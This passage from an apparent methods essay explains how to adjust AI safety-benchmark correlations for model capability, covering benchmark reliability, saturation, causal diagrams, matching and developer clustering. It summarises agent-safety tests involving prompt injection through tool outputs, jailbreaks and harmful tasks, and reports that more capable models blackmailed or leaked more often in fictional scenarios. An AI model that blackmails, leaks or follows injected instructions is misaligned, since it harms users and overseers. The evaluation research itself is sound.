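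Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learned after pretraining, including most of what it learned while being trained as an assistant. This makes it a better control for base models, or for checkpoints from one training run, than for released chat models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) still found that loss is informative about ability. The relationship between test performance and perplexity (the exponential of loss) returned when every model received the same fine-tuning for a test before being evaluated on it.

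A single knowledge test is cheap to run, and almost every model has a score, but it covers only part of general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, correlated scores for every pair among 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

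We can use these figures to roughly estimate a single test's reliability. If each test measured a shared capability plus its own independent noise, and all were equally noisy, the correlation between any two would equal the reliability of each, so a typical test would have a reliability of 0.73. In the example of probes and honesty, adjusting for such a test would give a partial correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.09.

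Even 0.73 is probably too high for a panel of recent models. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. One of its tests has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer model higher. Models released within a few months of each other are harder to rank. The individual correlations are also imprecise, since some pairs of tests have only five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about -0.43 to 0.98, although the median over all 136 pairs is less uncertain.

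A larger data set gives similar results. Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 between benchmarks, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0.52 means that they agree on 76% of pairs. If scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.71. When models received identical fine-tuning before each benchmark, tau rose to 0.76, or a rank correlation of about 0.92. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from models being unequally prepared for them.

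Fine-tuning every model before the capability test, as Zhang and colleagues did, would make that test a more reliable control. But it also changes the models, so measuring capability after fine-tuning and sycophancy before it would combine scores from two different versions of each model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the results also depend on the training data. Fine-tuning the same base model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce substantially different scores. For MMLU, the available training data emphasise reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

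A composite of several tests is more reliable than any one of them, because independent errors partly cancel. If each test has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ tests has reliability $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. At $r$ = 0.73, four tests give 0.92 and twelve give 0.97. In the example, the partial correlation falls to 0.18 with four tests and 0.13 with twelve, closer to the true value of 0.09.

Averaging test scores doesn't remove errors that the tests share, or account for abilities that none of them measures. Wang and colleagues averaged scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, before comparing the safety of AI agents. Neither test measures tool use or planning, so the researchers describe their results as adjusted only for that average. If two agents are equally knowledgeable but one plans better, the difference in planning still affects the adjusted safety score.

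Some of these leftover abilities vary by developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, the method Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score, to Epoch's benchmark data. The first component, general capability, captured about half the variance. The second, which was of borderline statistical significance, was higher for models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. If Claude models did well on an agent-safety test after adjustment for general capability, their skill as agents or Anthropic's safety training could explain the result.

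The same article gives two possible explanations for why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve everything, in which case one good control is enough. Or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all, in which case a safety comparison should control for the particular abilities that the safety test requires. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, though the article treats the second component as weak evidence for the explanation based on unrelated abilities.

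### A latent index and same-task accuracy

A composite normally needs every model to have taken every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this with item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI, a model with capability $C_m$ has an expected score on benchmark $b$ of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. Ho and colleagues fitted an early version with 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5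 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% credible interval, which gives some idea of how noisy the control is.

The index doesn't seem to depend much on which benchmarks go into it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 over 118 model versions. But both indices could be biased in the same way. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for benchmarks, and cites some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. Open-weight models would then look more capable than they are, and a closed model with the same index value would be more capable than an open-weight one.

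Like any single number, the ECI doesn't capture specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its estimated capability predicted, while Gemini models did better than predicted on an image-based one. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on the ECI scale depend on modelling assumptions. This matters much less when using only the models' ranks than when fitting a straight line from the index to a safety score.

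The narrowest control is accuracy on the task that the safety measure uses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) studied how often two models give the same wrong answer, controlling for their average accuracy on the same benchmark and the gap between their accuracies. This control suits a score affected by the scoring or knowledge route. For example, whether a model gives in to a user about economics depends more on what it knows about economics than on its average over 41 benchmarks. But same-task accuracy can be a very poor guide to general capability, as when GPT-2 Small beat Llama on the sentence-completion task.

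Because the control and the safety score use the same questions, they can also share errors. A model that happens to know those questions will do well on both, so the correction for reliability, which assumes independent errors, no longer applies. Measuring accuracy while the user is pushing a wrong answer causes a worse problem. Sycophancy then lowers the model's accuracy, so adjusting for accuracy removes part of the sycophancy the researcher wanted to measure. Measuring accuracy without the user's suggestion avoids this.

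### Ceilings on older tests

The ECI formula also shows why old tests make poor controls for new models. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of about 145 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%, so ten points of capability raise the expected score by 47 percentage points. By the same formula, models at 165 and 175 should score 98.4% and 99.8%. The same ten-point gap now changes the score by only 1.4 percentage points, so a researcher who matched models on ARC-AGI would treat these two as equal.

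When models score near a test's ceiling, noise makes up more of the variation in their scores. GPQA's hardest subset has 198 questions. Suppose a panel of models averages 60% on it, with true accuracies that have a standard deviation of 12 points. Random variation in the questions adds an error of about 3.5 points, so the test's reliability is 0.92. If the panel instead averages 93% and true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error is about 1.8 points and reliability falls to 0.55. The test will be even less reliable as a measure of general capability, because these figures cover only how reliably it measures accuracy on such questions.

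The second panel is closer to the situation in 2026. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and says that many classic tests in science, mathematics and coding are too. Even tests made of long tasks are nearing saturation. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in one such set, from the evaluation organisation METR.

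Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, then converted the result into an index that approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, and keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference.

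The number 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the top five models on a 198-question test score between 88% and 92%, the test's index is 0.88, which they class as high saturation. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.17, which they class as low. They report that switching to the actual number keeps the benchmarks in a similar order but leaves only 18% of them in the same class, so their ranking of benchmarks is firmer evidence than their count.

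A saturated test can still separate weak models from strong ones, so it may work as a control in a panel that contains both. For a panel of leading models, a researcher needs tests on which those models' scores are spread across the middle of the range. The ECI similarly includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%.

### What adjustment means in three causal diagrams

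Even a perfectly reliable control can answer the wrong question. What adjustment does depends on how capability, the safety score and the other variables affect one another. In the simplest case, capability is a common cause:

$$\text{probe score} \leftarrow \text{capability} \rightarrow \text{honesty}$$

If this diagram is right, the probe score and honesty are connected only through capability, so adjusting for capability should bring their correlation to zero. Adjustment shows whether, among equally capable models, those with better probe scores tend to be more honest. If they do, the probe may be detecting something relevant to honesty, or the two scores may have another common cause, such as a developer's training recipe.

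In the second diagram, capability is a step on the causal path. A developer gives a model extra training, which affects sycophancy partly by making the model more capable:

$$\text{extra training} \rightarrow \text{capability} \rightarrow \text{sycophancy}$$

$$\text{extra training} \rightarrow \text{sycophancy}$$

Suppose training makes a model more capable, which lowers its sycophancy rate by 4 points, but also rewards it for pleasing users, which raises the rate by 1 point. The rate falls by 3 points overall, but after adjustment for capability, the training appears to raise it by 1 point. The overall change is useful to anyone choosing between the old and new models, while the adjusted change is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the training method itself encourages flattery.

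The second figure is also harder to estimate. A model without the extra training may match the capability of a model with it only because the first model had better data. If better data also reduce sycophancy, comparing the two will make the extra training look worse than it is. Adjusting for capability, as a step on the path from the extra training to sycophancy, therefore requires the researcher to control for anything else that affects both capability and sycophancy, even if the developer assigned the extra training at random.

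In the third diagram, capability and safety both affect whether a developer releases a model:

$$\text{capability} \rightarrow \text{release} \leftarrow \text{safety}$$

Imagine that developers train 400 models, with 100 in each combination of capable or weak and safe or unsafe, so capability and safety are unrelated. They release any model that is capable or safe and withhold the 100 that are neither. Among the released models, half of the capable ones and all of the weak ones are safe, so capability and safety have a correlation of -0.5 even though neither affects the other.

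Selection creates a correlation between capability and safety when a model's strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Real release decisions probably involve some of this trade-off, because a developer may accept more risk from a model that is far more useful. If developers released only models that met separate standards for capability and safety, the panel would cover a narrower range, but selection wouldn't create a correlation.

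Adjusting for capability doesn't correct for the absence of unreleased models from the data. Researchers can use it to describe how safety scores vary among released models of equal capability, which is what a customer choosing between them needs to know. To learn how capability affects safety across all the models that developers train, researchers need data on unreleased models or have to train models themselves.

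### Matching models on capability

Instead of fitting a line, a researcher can match models of about the same capability and compare their safety scores directly. This avoids assuming that safety changes with capability in a straight line. Matching also shows when two developers have no comparable models, as when one's range from 145 to 155 on the ECI and the other's from 125 to 135. A regression would still produce an adjusted difference in that case, but that estimate would depend entirely on the assumption that each developer's trend continues across the gap.

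Matching on capability requires many candidates to choose from. Tieman and Markou tested whether groups of five models that generate text in different ways are less likely to all make the same mistake. Their 38 models formed 501,942 possible groups, so they could compare the groups they selected with random ones that had similar average accuracy and similar gaps between members. They then used regression to correct for the small remaining differences in accuracy. Someone comparing individual models from two developers may have only five or ten on each side, which may be too few for close matches.

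Matching on noisy scores introduces another bias, regression to the mean. Suppose the first developer's models average 150 in true capability, the second's average 130, and the capability score has a reliability of 0.7 within each group. A researcher matches two models, one from each developer, that both score 140. The first model scored below its developer's average, partly because of measurement error, so its true capability is probably about 150 - 0.7 × 10, or 143. The second scored above its developer's average, probably also partly because of error, and its true capability is about 130 + 0.7 × 10, or 137. The two models have the same score but still differ in true capability by about 6 points, 30% of the original gap.

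A second, independent capability test would reveal the problem, because each model's score would tend to move back towards its developer's average. If the researcher knows the score's reliability, matching on the estimated true values of 143 and 137 is better than matching on the raw scores. A more reliable score would also reduce the bias. At a reliability of 0.95, the difference between the estimated true values would be about 1 point instead of 6.

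### Residuals from a fitted accuracy line

A researcher can compare each model's result with the result its capability predicts, instead of looking for a match. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a study of 204 models trained to recognise objects in photographs. Developers often called a model robust if it did well on unfamiliar photographs, but it might have done well simply because it was better at recognising objects in general.

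In one of their hypothetical cases, a model gets 80% of familiar photographs right and 75% of unfamiliar ones, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better on the unfamiliar photographs, but it loses 14 points in moving to them and the first loses only 5. To decide how much loss to expect, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to 78 standard models that had no special training for robustness. They called a model's distance above the line its effective robustness:

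$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy on unfamiliar photographs} - \beta(\text{accuracy on familiar photographs})$$

$\beta$ is the line's prediction. The line was fitted after converting each accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, it explained nearly all the variation among standard models. Most methods for improving robustness did not raise models above the line. The main exception was training on much more varied data, which put even the best models only about 1 to 2 points above it.

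A safety researcher can do the same with a safety score and a capability score. Partial correlation uses residuals of this kind. The method worked well for image models because the line fitted closely. But if safety correlates with capability at 0.70, the line explains only 49% of the variance in safety scores, and the residual contains everything else, including measurement noise. It is also hard to decide which models should define the line, because nearly every released chat model has had some safety training. Taori and colleagues had dozens of models without robustness training.

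A residual can also improve because capability has fallen. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images. On frames from videos, these models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But for those with one common architecture, the training lowered accuracy on the difficult frames by an average of 8.5 points. They were still above the line because their accuracy on the easier frames had fallen too. Safety training could similarly leave a model safer than expected for its reduced capability but less safe than it was before. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the before-and-after change, which they call relative robustness.

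A straight line can also be a poor fit for the relationship between capability and a test score. One image test set contained only photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models. A safety test built from prompts that one chat model failed on could show a similar bend, and fitting a single line to all the models would then produce misleading residuals on both sides of the bend.

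The choice of control can reverse the result. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by testing them on new photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. When the control was accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models looked more robust, scoring on average 3.91 points higher than predicted from that control. When the control was accuracy on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 models looked more robust. Accuracy on either collection understated the ability of models trained on the other, which made those models look more robust.

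When Shi and colleagues used both accuracies together, the ImageNet models' advantage fell to 0.56 points. Chat models have the same problem, since some developers train heavily on exam-style questions and others don't. If MMLU is the control, models with less of this practice will look safer than predicted if safety rises with capability, and less safe if it falls. Adding tests that suit the other developers' training should reduce the error, as using both accuracies did for the image models.

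## Partial correlations in panels of released models

A company building an AI agent may choose between models by their scores on a single safety test. Wang and colleagues asked whether the choice of test matters, and whether any of the scores predicts a model's behaviour better than general knowledge alone does. They ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models released by nine developers in 2024 and 2025, and used partial rank correlation to adjust the results for capability.

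### An audit of agent-safety tests

In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the model is itself the agent, and the text its tools return contains an attacker's instructions, which a safe agent ignores. In AgentHarm, an agent is given harmful tasks and gets a better safety score the less of each task it completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the comparisons use the other three tests.

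The capability control was the average of each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. Wang and colleagues collected three further results for the safety scores to predict. The first was success on 40 multi-step retail tasks, and the second was how often a model avoided blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions from fictional scenarios. For the third, they gave each model 50 forbidden requests embedded in three published jailbreaks.

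| Predictor | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | -0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, share of harmless records recognised | -0.09 | 0.37 | -0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | -0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | -0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Every row but the first is adjusted for capability, and each figure covers 19 to 21 models.

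More knowledgeable models completed more tasks but also blackmailed or leaked more often. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding these behaviors is imprecise by itself, with a 95% interval from -0.85 to 0.09. The difference between the two correlations is 1.00 on the 20 models with both results, and its interval, 0.49 to 1.48, excludes zero. Leaving out any one developer keeps the difference between 0.90 and 1.16. Adjusting for this composite therefore makes knowledgeable models look worse at tasks, and better at avoiding blackmail, than they do on raw scores.

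The one adjusted correlation that stands out is 0.72, between doing less of AgentHarm's harmful work and resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the adjusted scores among the models, a correlation that strong came up about 5 times in 10,000. But both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so they partly measure the same thing. Their agreement is still informative, because Desai and colleagues often found that safety tests of one concept disagreed. It doesn't make AgentHarm a test of safety in general, and AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks is only 0.13.

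Since AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, models' incompetence at the tasks might have contributed to the correlation of 0.72. It probably didn't contribute much, because replacing the AgentHarm score with each model's refusal rate gives 0.67. The missing results for Command-R and Qwen 2.5 7B, which produced no usable AgentHarm score, are harder to dismiss. The correlation stays between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever scores the two models are given, but if both had scored 0.90, the interval would run from -0.22 to 0.90.

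### How a score counts errors

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A program that answers "unsafe" for every record has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so $\pi$ is 0.527 and the program's F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

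F1 can mislead badly because it can give very different models nearly the same score. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records, so it behaved almost exactly like the program, yet its F1 also works out at about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recognition rates, separates them clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama.

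The choice of metric also determines how closely R-Judge tracks capability. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy and 0.16 for the share of harmless records recognised. Adjusting for capability doesn't settle which metric to use. On the 18 models that completed all three main tests, the adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.41 for recognising harmless records and -0.46 for catching unsafe ones. Neither is statistically significant, but reporting only the first would suggest that models that do better on R-Judge behave more safely, and reporting only the second would suggest the opposite. A model that answers "unsafe" more often catches more unsafe records but recognises fewer harmless ones, and controlling for capability doesn't remove this effect.

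Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found an even sharper reversal in *Is Capability a Liability?*, a study of forecasting. They asked 28 models to forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as the size of a treasury, and to give a range of possible values. On the kinds of question where values often fell, they scored the same forecasts in two ways. More capable models did better when the score covered only the probability of ending above a set threshold (a correlation of 0.50), but worse when it covered the whole range of values (-0.51). The more capable models had raised the top of their ranges to follow growth that later broke down.

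Capability can also affect a score through unusable answers. InjecAgent's usual score excludes them, and the share of usable answers ranged from 39% to 100% and rose with capability (correlation 0.55). Llama 3.1 8B resisted 32% of the attacks it gave usable answers to. Its rate over all 300 attacks could be anywhere from 12%, if every unusable answer counts as a successful attack, to 74%, if every one counts as safe. Wang and colleagues recomputed their adjusted correlations under both assumptions, and none of their conclusions changed.

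### What a small panel can show

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 between AgentHarm safety and the share of harmless R-Judge records recognised as harmless. In their first seven models, the correlation was -0.64, which looked like a plausible trade-off in which models that refuse harmful jobs also raise more false alarms.

Seven models can easily produce such a result by chance. If two scores are unrelated, a rank correlation of 0.64 or stronger, in either direction, occurs about 14% of the time, and one of 0.50 or stronger about 27% of the time. Similarly, a quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 models reached 0.50. The later figure is also unstable, ranging from -0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer is left out. The larger panel therefore removes the evidence for a trade-off but doesn't show that none exists.

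A study of 18 models has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.62 or larger. It would detect a true correlation of 0.40 only about 35% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 47 independent models for a correlation of 0.40 and about 85 for one of 0.30. Significant results from small panels also tend to overstate the correlation. With 18 models and one control variable, an estimate must exceed about 0.48 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.30, every significant positive estimate is at least 60% too high.

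This limits what we can conclude from the weak correlations in the table. None of the safety scores predicted task success after adjustment, but AgentHarm's interval runs from -0.79 to 0.23, so the relationship could still be fairly strong and negative, or weak and positive.

The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks also weakened, from -0.44 to -0.16, when Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models for a total of 40. Among the new models alone, it was 0.07. Before collecting the larger second batch, they had predicted that the correlation would fall between -0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude -0.44. The estimate of -0.16 fell within the predicted range, but its interval, from -0.54 to 0.22, still included -0.44.

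The weakening may be chance, since the interval for the change runs from -0.25 to 0.78. A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain it, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix have a median correlation of -0.17. Newer training might explain it, but these data can't establish that. The pooled figure isn't an independent replication, since it includes the 21 models that first suggested the pattern.

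### Related models are not independent observations

All these calculations assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Two models built on the same base model share most of their training, and two from the same developer usually share data and safety methods. If one developer happens to be good at both capability and safety, its six models reflect a single coincidence, but the calculations count them as six independent observations.

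The overlap shows up in the models' mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers adjusted for shared developer and architecture.

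Developer labels don't capture every connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

How much the dependence matters for a correlation depends on both scores. Suppose a panel has $m$ models from each developer, and let $c_X$ and $c_Y$ be the shares of variance in the two scores that come from differences between developers. If the true correlation is near zero, the variance of its estimate grows by a factor of about

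$$1 + (m-1)\,c_X\,c_Y$$

With 20 models, four per developer, and a share of 0.7 for each score, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.47, so the 20 models carry about as much information as eight independent ones. If only one of the scores clusters by developer, the factor stays close to 1.

One remedy is to resample developers instead of models. Wang and colleagues did this for the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, which covers 19 models from eight developers. They considered every way of drawing eight developers with replacement, including all of a developer's models each time it was drawn, so some draws had no OpenAI models and others counted them several times. The resulting 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.97, compared with roughly 0.38 to 0.89 if the 19 models were independent. Eight developers are very few for this method, and Wang and colleagues treat the interval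 as a description of how much the result depends on particular developers, not as a formal test.

Another remedy is to thin out the panel. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their 28 models include near-duplicates, such as two names for one Mistral model and a Grok model with reasoning switched on and off. They recomputed the correlation between capability and long-range forecasting, this time over all the kinds of question, in several ways:

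| Models included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | -0.42 |
| All but one developer's, leaving out each in turn | 18 or more | -0.35 to -0.53 |
| The most capable from each release family | 16 | -0.68 |
| The least capable from each release family | 16 | -0.55 |
| The most capable from each developer | 7 | -0.54 |

They also picked one model per family at random 10,000 times, and the correlation was negative every time, so near-duplicates didn't create this result. Thinning the panel to one model per developer makes the correlation stronger than in the full panel, but it is no longer statistically significant.

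Comparing models from the same developer removes the effect of anything constant about that developer. Merrill and colleagues found correlations of -0.80 among ten OpenAI models and -0.82 among five Anthropic models, on the kinds of question where values often fell. The Anthropic correlation has a p-value of 0.13. Five models can appear in 120 orders, so a perfect ordering would have a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017 (about 0.03 here, because two of the models tie on capability). Merrill and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe 0.13 as the natural floor for five models. The Anthropic result is in the same direction as the OpenAI one but is weak evidence by itself.

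They also argue that post-training stays roughly the same across a developer's models, so that only capability varies. This is hard to accept for a series that runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, because newer models usually also use newer training methods.

In the audit of agent-safety tests, the correlations within developers are much less consistent. In the larger panel, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.71 for Anthropic and 0.59 for OpenAI, but -0.90 for Qwen and -1.00 for Mistral. The average, weighted by the number of models, was -0.14. Mistral's correlation comes from four models, and four unrelated pairs of scores would give a correlation of 1.00 or -1.00 by chance 8% of the time.

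Differences between developers were easier to see. Three models had similar capability scores, but on avoiding blackmail and leaks o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in this score and 57% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. These differences may come from safety training or from agent skills that the two knowledge tests don't measure.

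### Comparing pairs of models

Tieman and Markou studied wrong answers shared by pairs of models, and comparing pairs raises a different capability problem. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. To measure how differently two models write, they tested how well the two models' answers compress together, after removing what text length and the mix of characters would predict. Answers with a similar structure compress better together than apart. They then compared this measure with how much more often than chance each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks.

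A pair has no single capability, so they control for both average accuracy and the accuracy gap. The average alone isn't enough. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong, both get 14% wrong. A pair with accuracies of 95% and 55% has the same average, but both models are wrong on only 5% of such questions. Subtracting chance agreement removes only some of this effect, because the chance formula assumes a model's error rate is the same on every question, while models tend to fail together on the hard ones.

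With no controls, the correlation between writing differently and sharing wrong answers was -0.269. Controlling for the gap alone brought it close to zero, at -0.053, while controlling for both gave -0.148.

The result also depended on how capability entered the calculation:

| Form of the two capability controls | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | -0.077 | -0.188 to 0.034 |
| Quadratic (adds squares and the product) | -0.140 | -0.246 to -0.035 |
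| Ranks | -0.148 | -0.245 to -0.050 |

The linear version would leave the question open, while the other two point to a modest relationship. The linear version is the weaker choice because the relationship between capability and shared errors is curved. After the linear adjustment, the squares and the product still explained about 30% of the remaining variation in shared errors, so the adjustment had left much of capability's influence in place. Tieman and Markou could check this because they had 703 pairs, but a curve would be much harder to detect in a panel of 20 models.

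Those pairs aren't 703 independent observations, since each model belongs to 37 of them. Suppose every model shifts all its pairs by some amount, with variance $\sigma_g^2$, and each pair has its own further variation, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The variance of an average over all pairs of $M$ models is

$$\frac{4\sigma_g^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows. Differences between individual models account for 58.6% of the variance in the ranked writing measure, so an average over 703 pairs is about as precise as one over 32 independent pairs. For each benchmark, Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models, rebuilt the pairs and recalculated the correlation 2,000 times. In simulations with no true relationship, the intervals from this method wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, so they are if anything slightly cautious.

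They also removed each model's typical value from every pair it belongs to, so a model that shares many errors with every other model, perhaps because it is weak, no longer stands out. This also removes the pair's average accuracy, which is a sum of two single-model terms. The remaining correlation tests whether pairs that differ more than is usual for their two models also share fewer errors than usual. With this adjustment, and with the similarity in meaning between the answers held fixed, the correlation was -0.257. No trait of a single model can explain that result, but a combination of traits might, such as both models being weak, so they kept the accuracy gap as a control and added the product of the two accuracies.

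Sometimes accuracy can be separated from shared errors without a regression. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is exactly

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

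With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving the error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%.

The measured results followed the same pattern. When Gorbett and colleagues took the models' judgements from probes on their activations instead of from their written answers, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25), so the improvement came entirely from higher accuracy. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe but cut shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly.

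Even with this formula, the error correlation still depends on accuracy. If one model errs on 5% of false claims and the other on 45%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.25, even if the second model makes every error the first makes. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a share of its maximum possible value.

### Many observations inside one model

Capability can't vary if every observation comes from the same model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used this design to find out when steering works. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They built each vector by averaging the difference in activations between desired and undesired answers. They defined steerability as how much the model's preference for the desired answer rises with each unit of the vector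 added.

Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio. With $\mu$ for the average difference and $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ for the covariance matrices of the activations for desired and undesired answers, it is

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The denominator is the total spread within the two groups, so the ratio is high when the groups lie far apart and each is compact. Bhattarai and Alhanai calculated it for 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety at different layers of each model, treating each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. Within each of six models, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82.

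Task accuracy could still have contributed to these correlations. For example, a model may be more accurate on definitions than on fictional worlds, and so both separate true from false statements better and respond more to steering on the definitions dataset. Controlling for the dataset removes such differences by comparing only layers within the same dataset. For Qwen 3 14B, this lowered the rank correlation from 0.68 to 0.43. Across all six models, the correlation was 0.56 with the dataset controlled and 0.72 with the layer controlled, so a substantial relationship remained either way.

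A longer $\mu$ could also raise both scores, because steering adds multiples of $\mu$ and the numerator of the ratio is the squared length of $\mu$. Length doesn't fully explain the correlations, because a measure that uses only the direction of $\mu$ had correlations almost as high, from 0.63 to 0.82.

The observations in this design aren't independent either, because neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations. For Qwen 3 4B, the correlation of 0.81 has an interval of 0.78 to 0.83. If the 38 datasets were the independent observations, the interval would be about 0.66 to 0.90, which still indicates a strong correlation but is a much less precise estimate.

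None of this establishes that a model with a higher ratio is easier to steer than a model with a lower one. Suppose that within each of two models, a higher ratio goes with easier steering. Model A's ratios run from 1 to 3 and its steerability from 5 to 7, while model B's ratios run from 4 to 6 and its steerability from 2 to 4. Model B then has the higher ratios but is harder to steer. To find out which pattern holds across real models, researchers would have to compare many of them while controlling for capability.

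## Chain-of-thought faithfulness scores and accuracy

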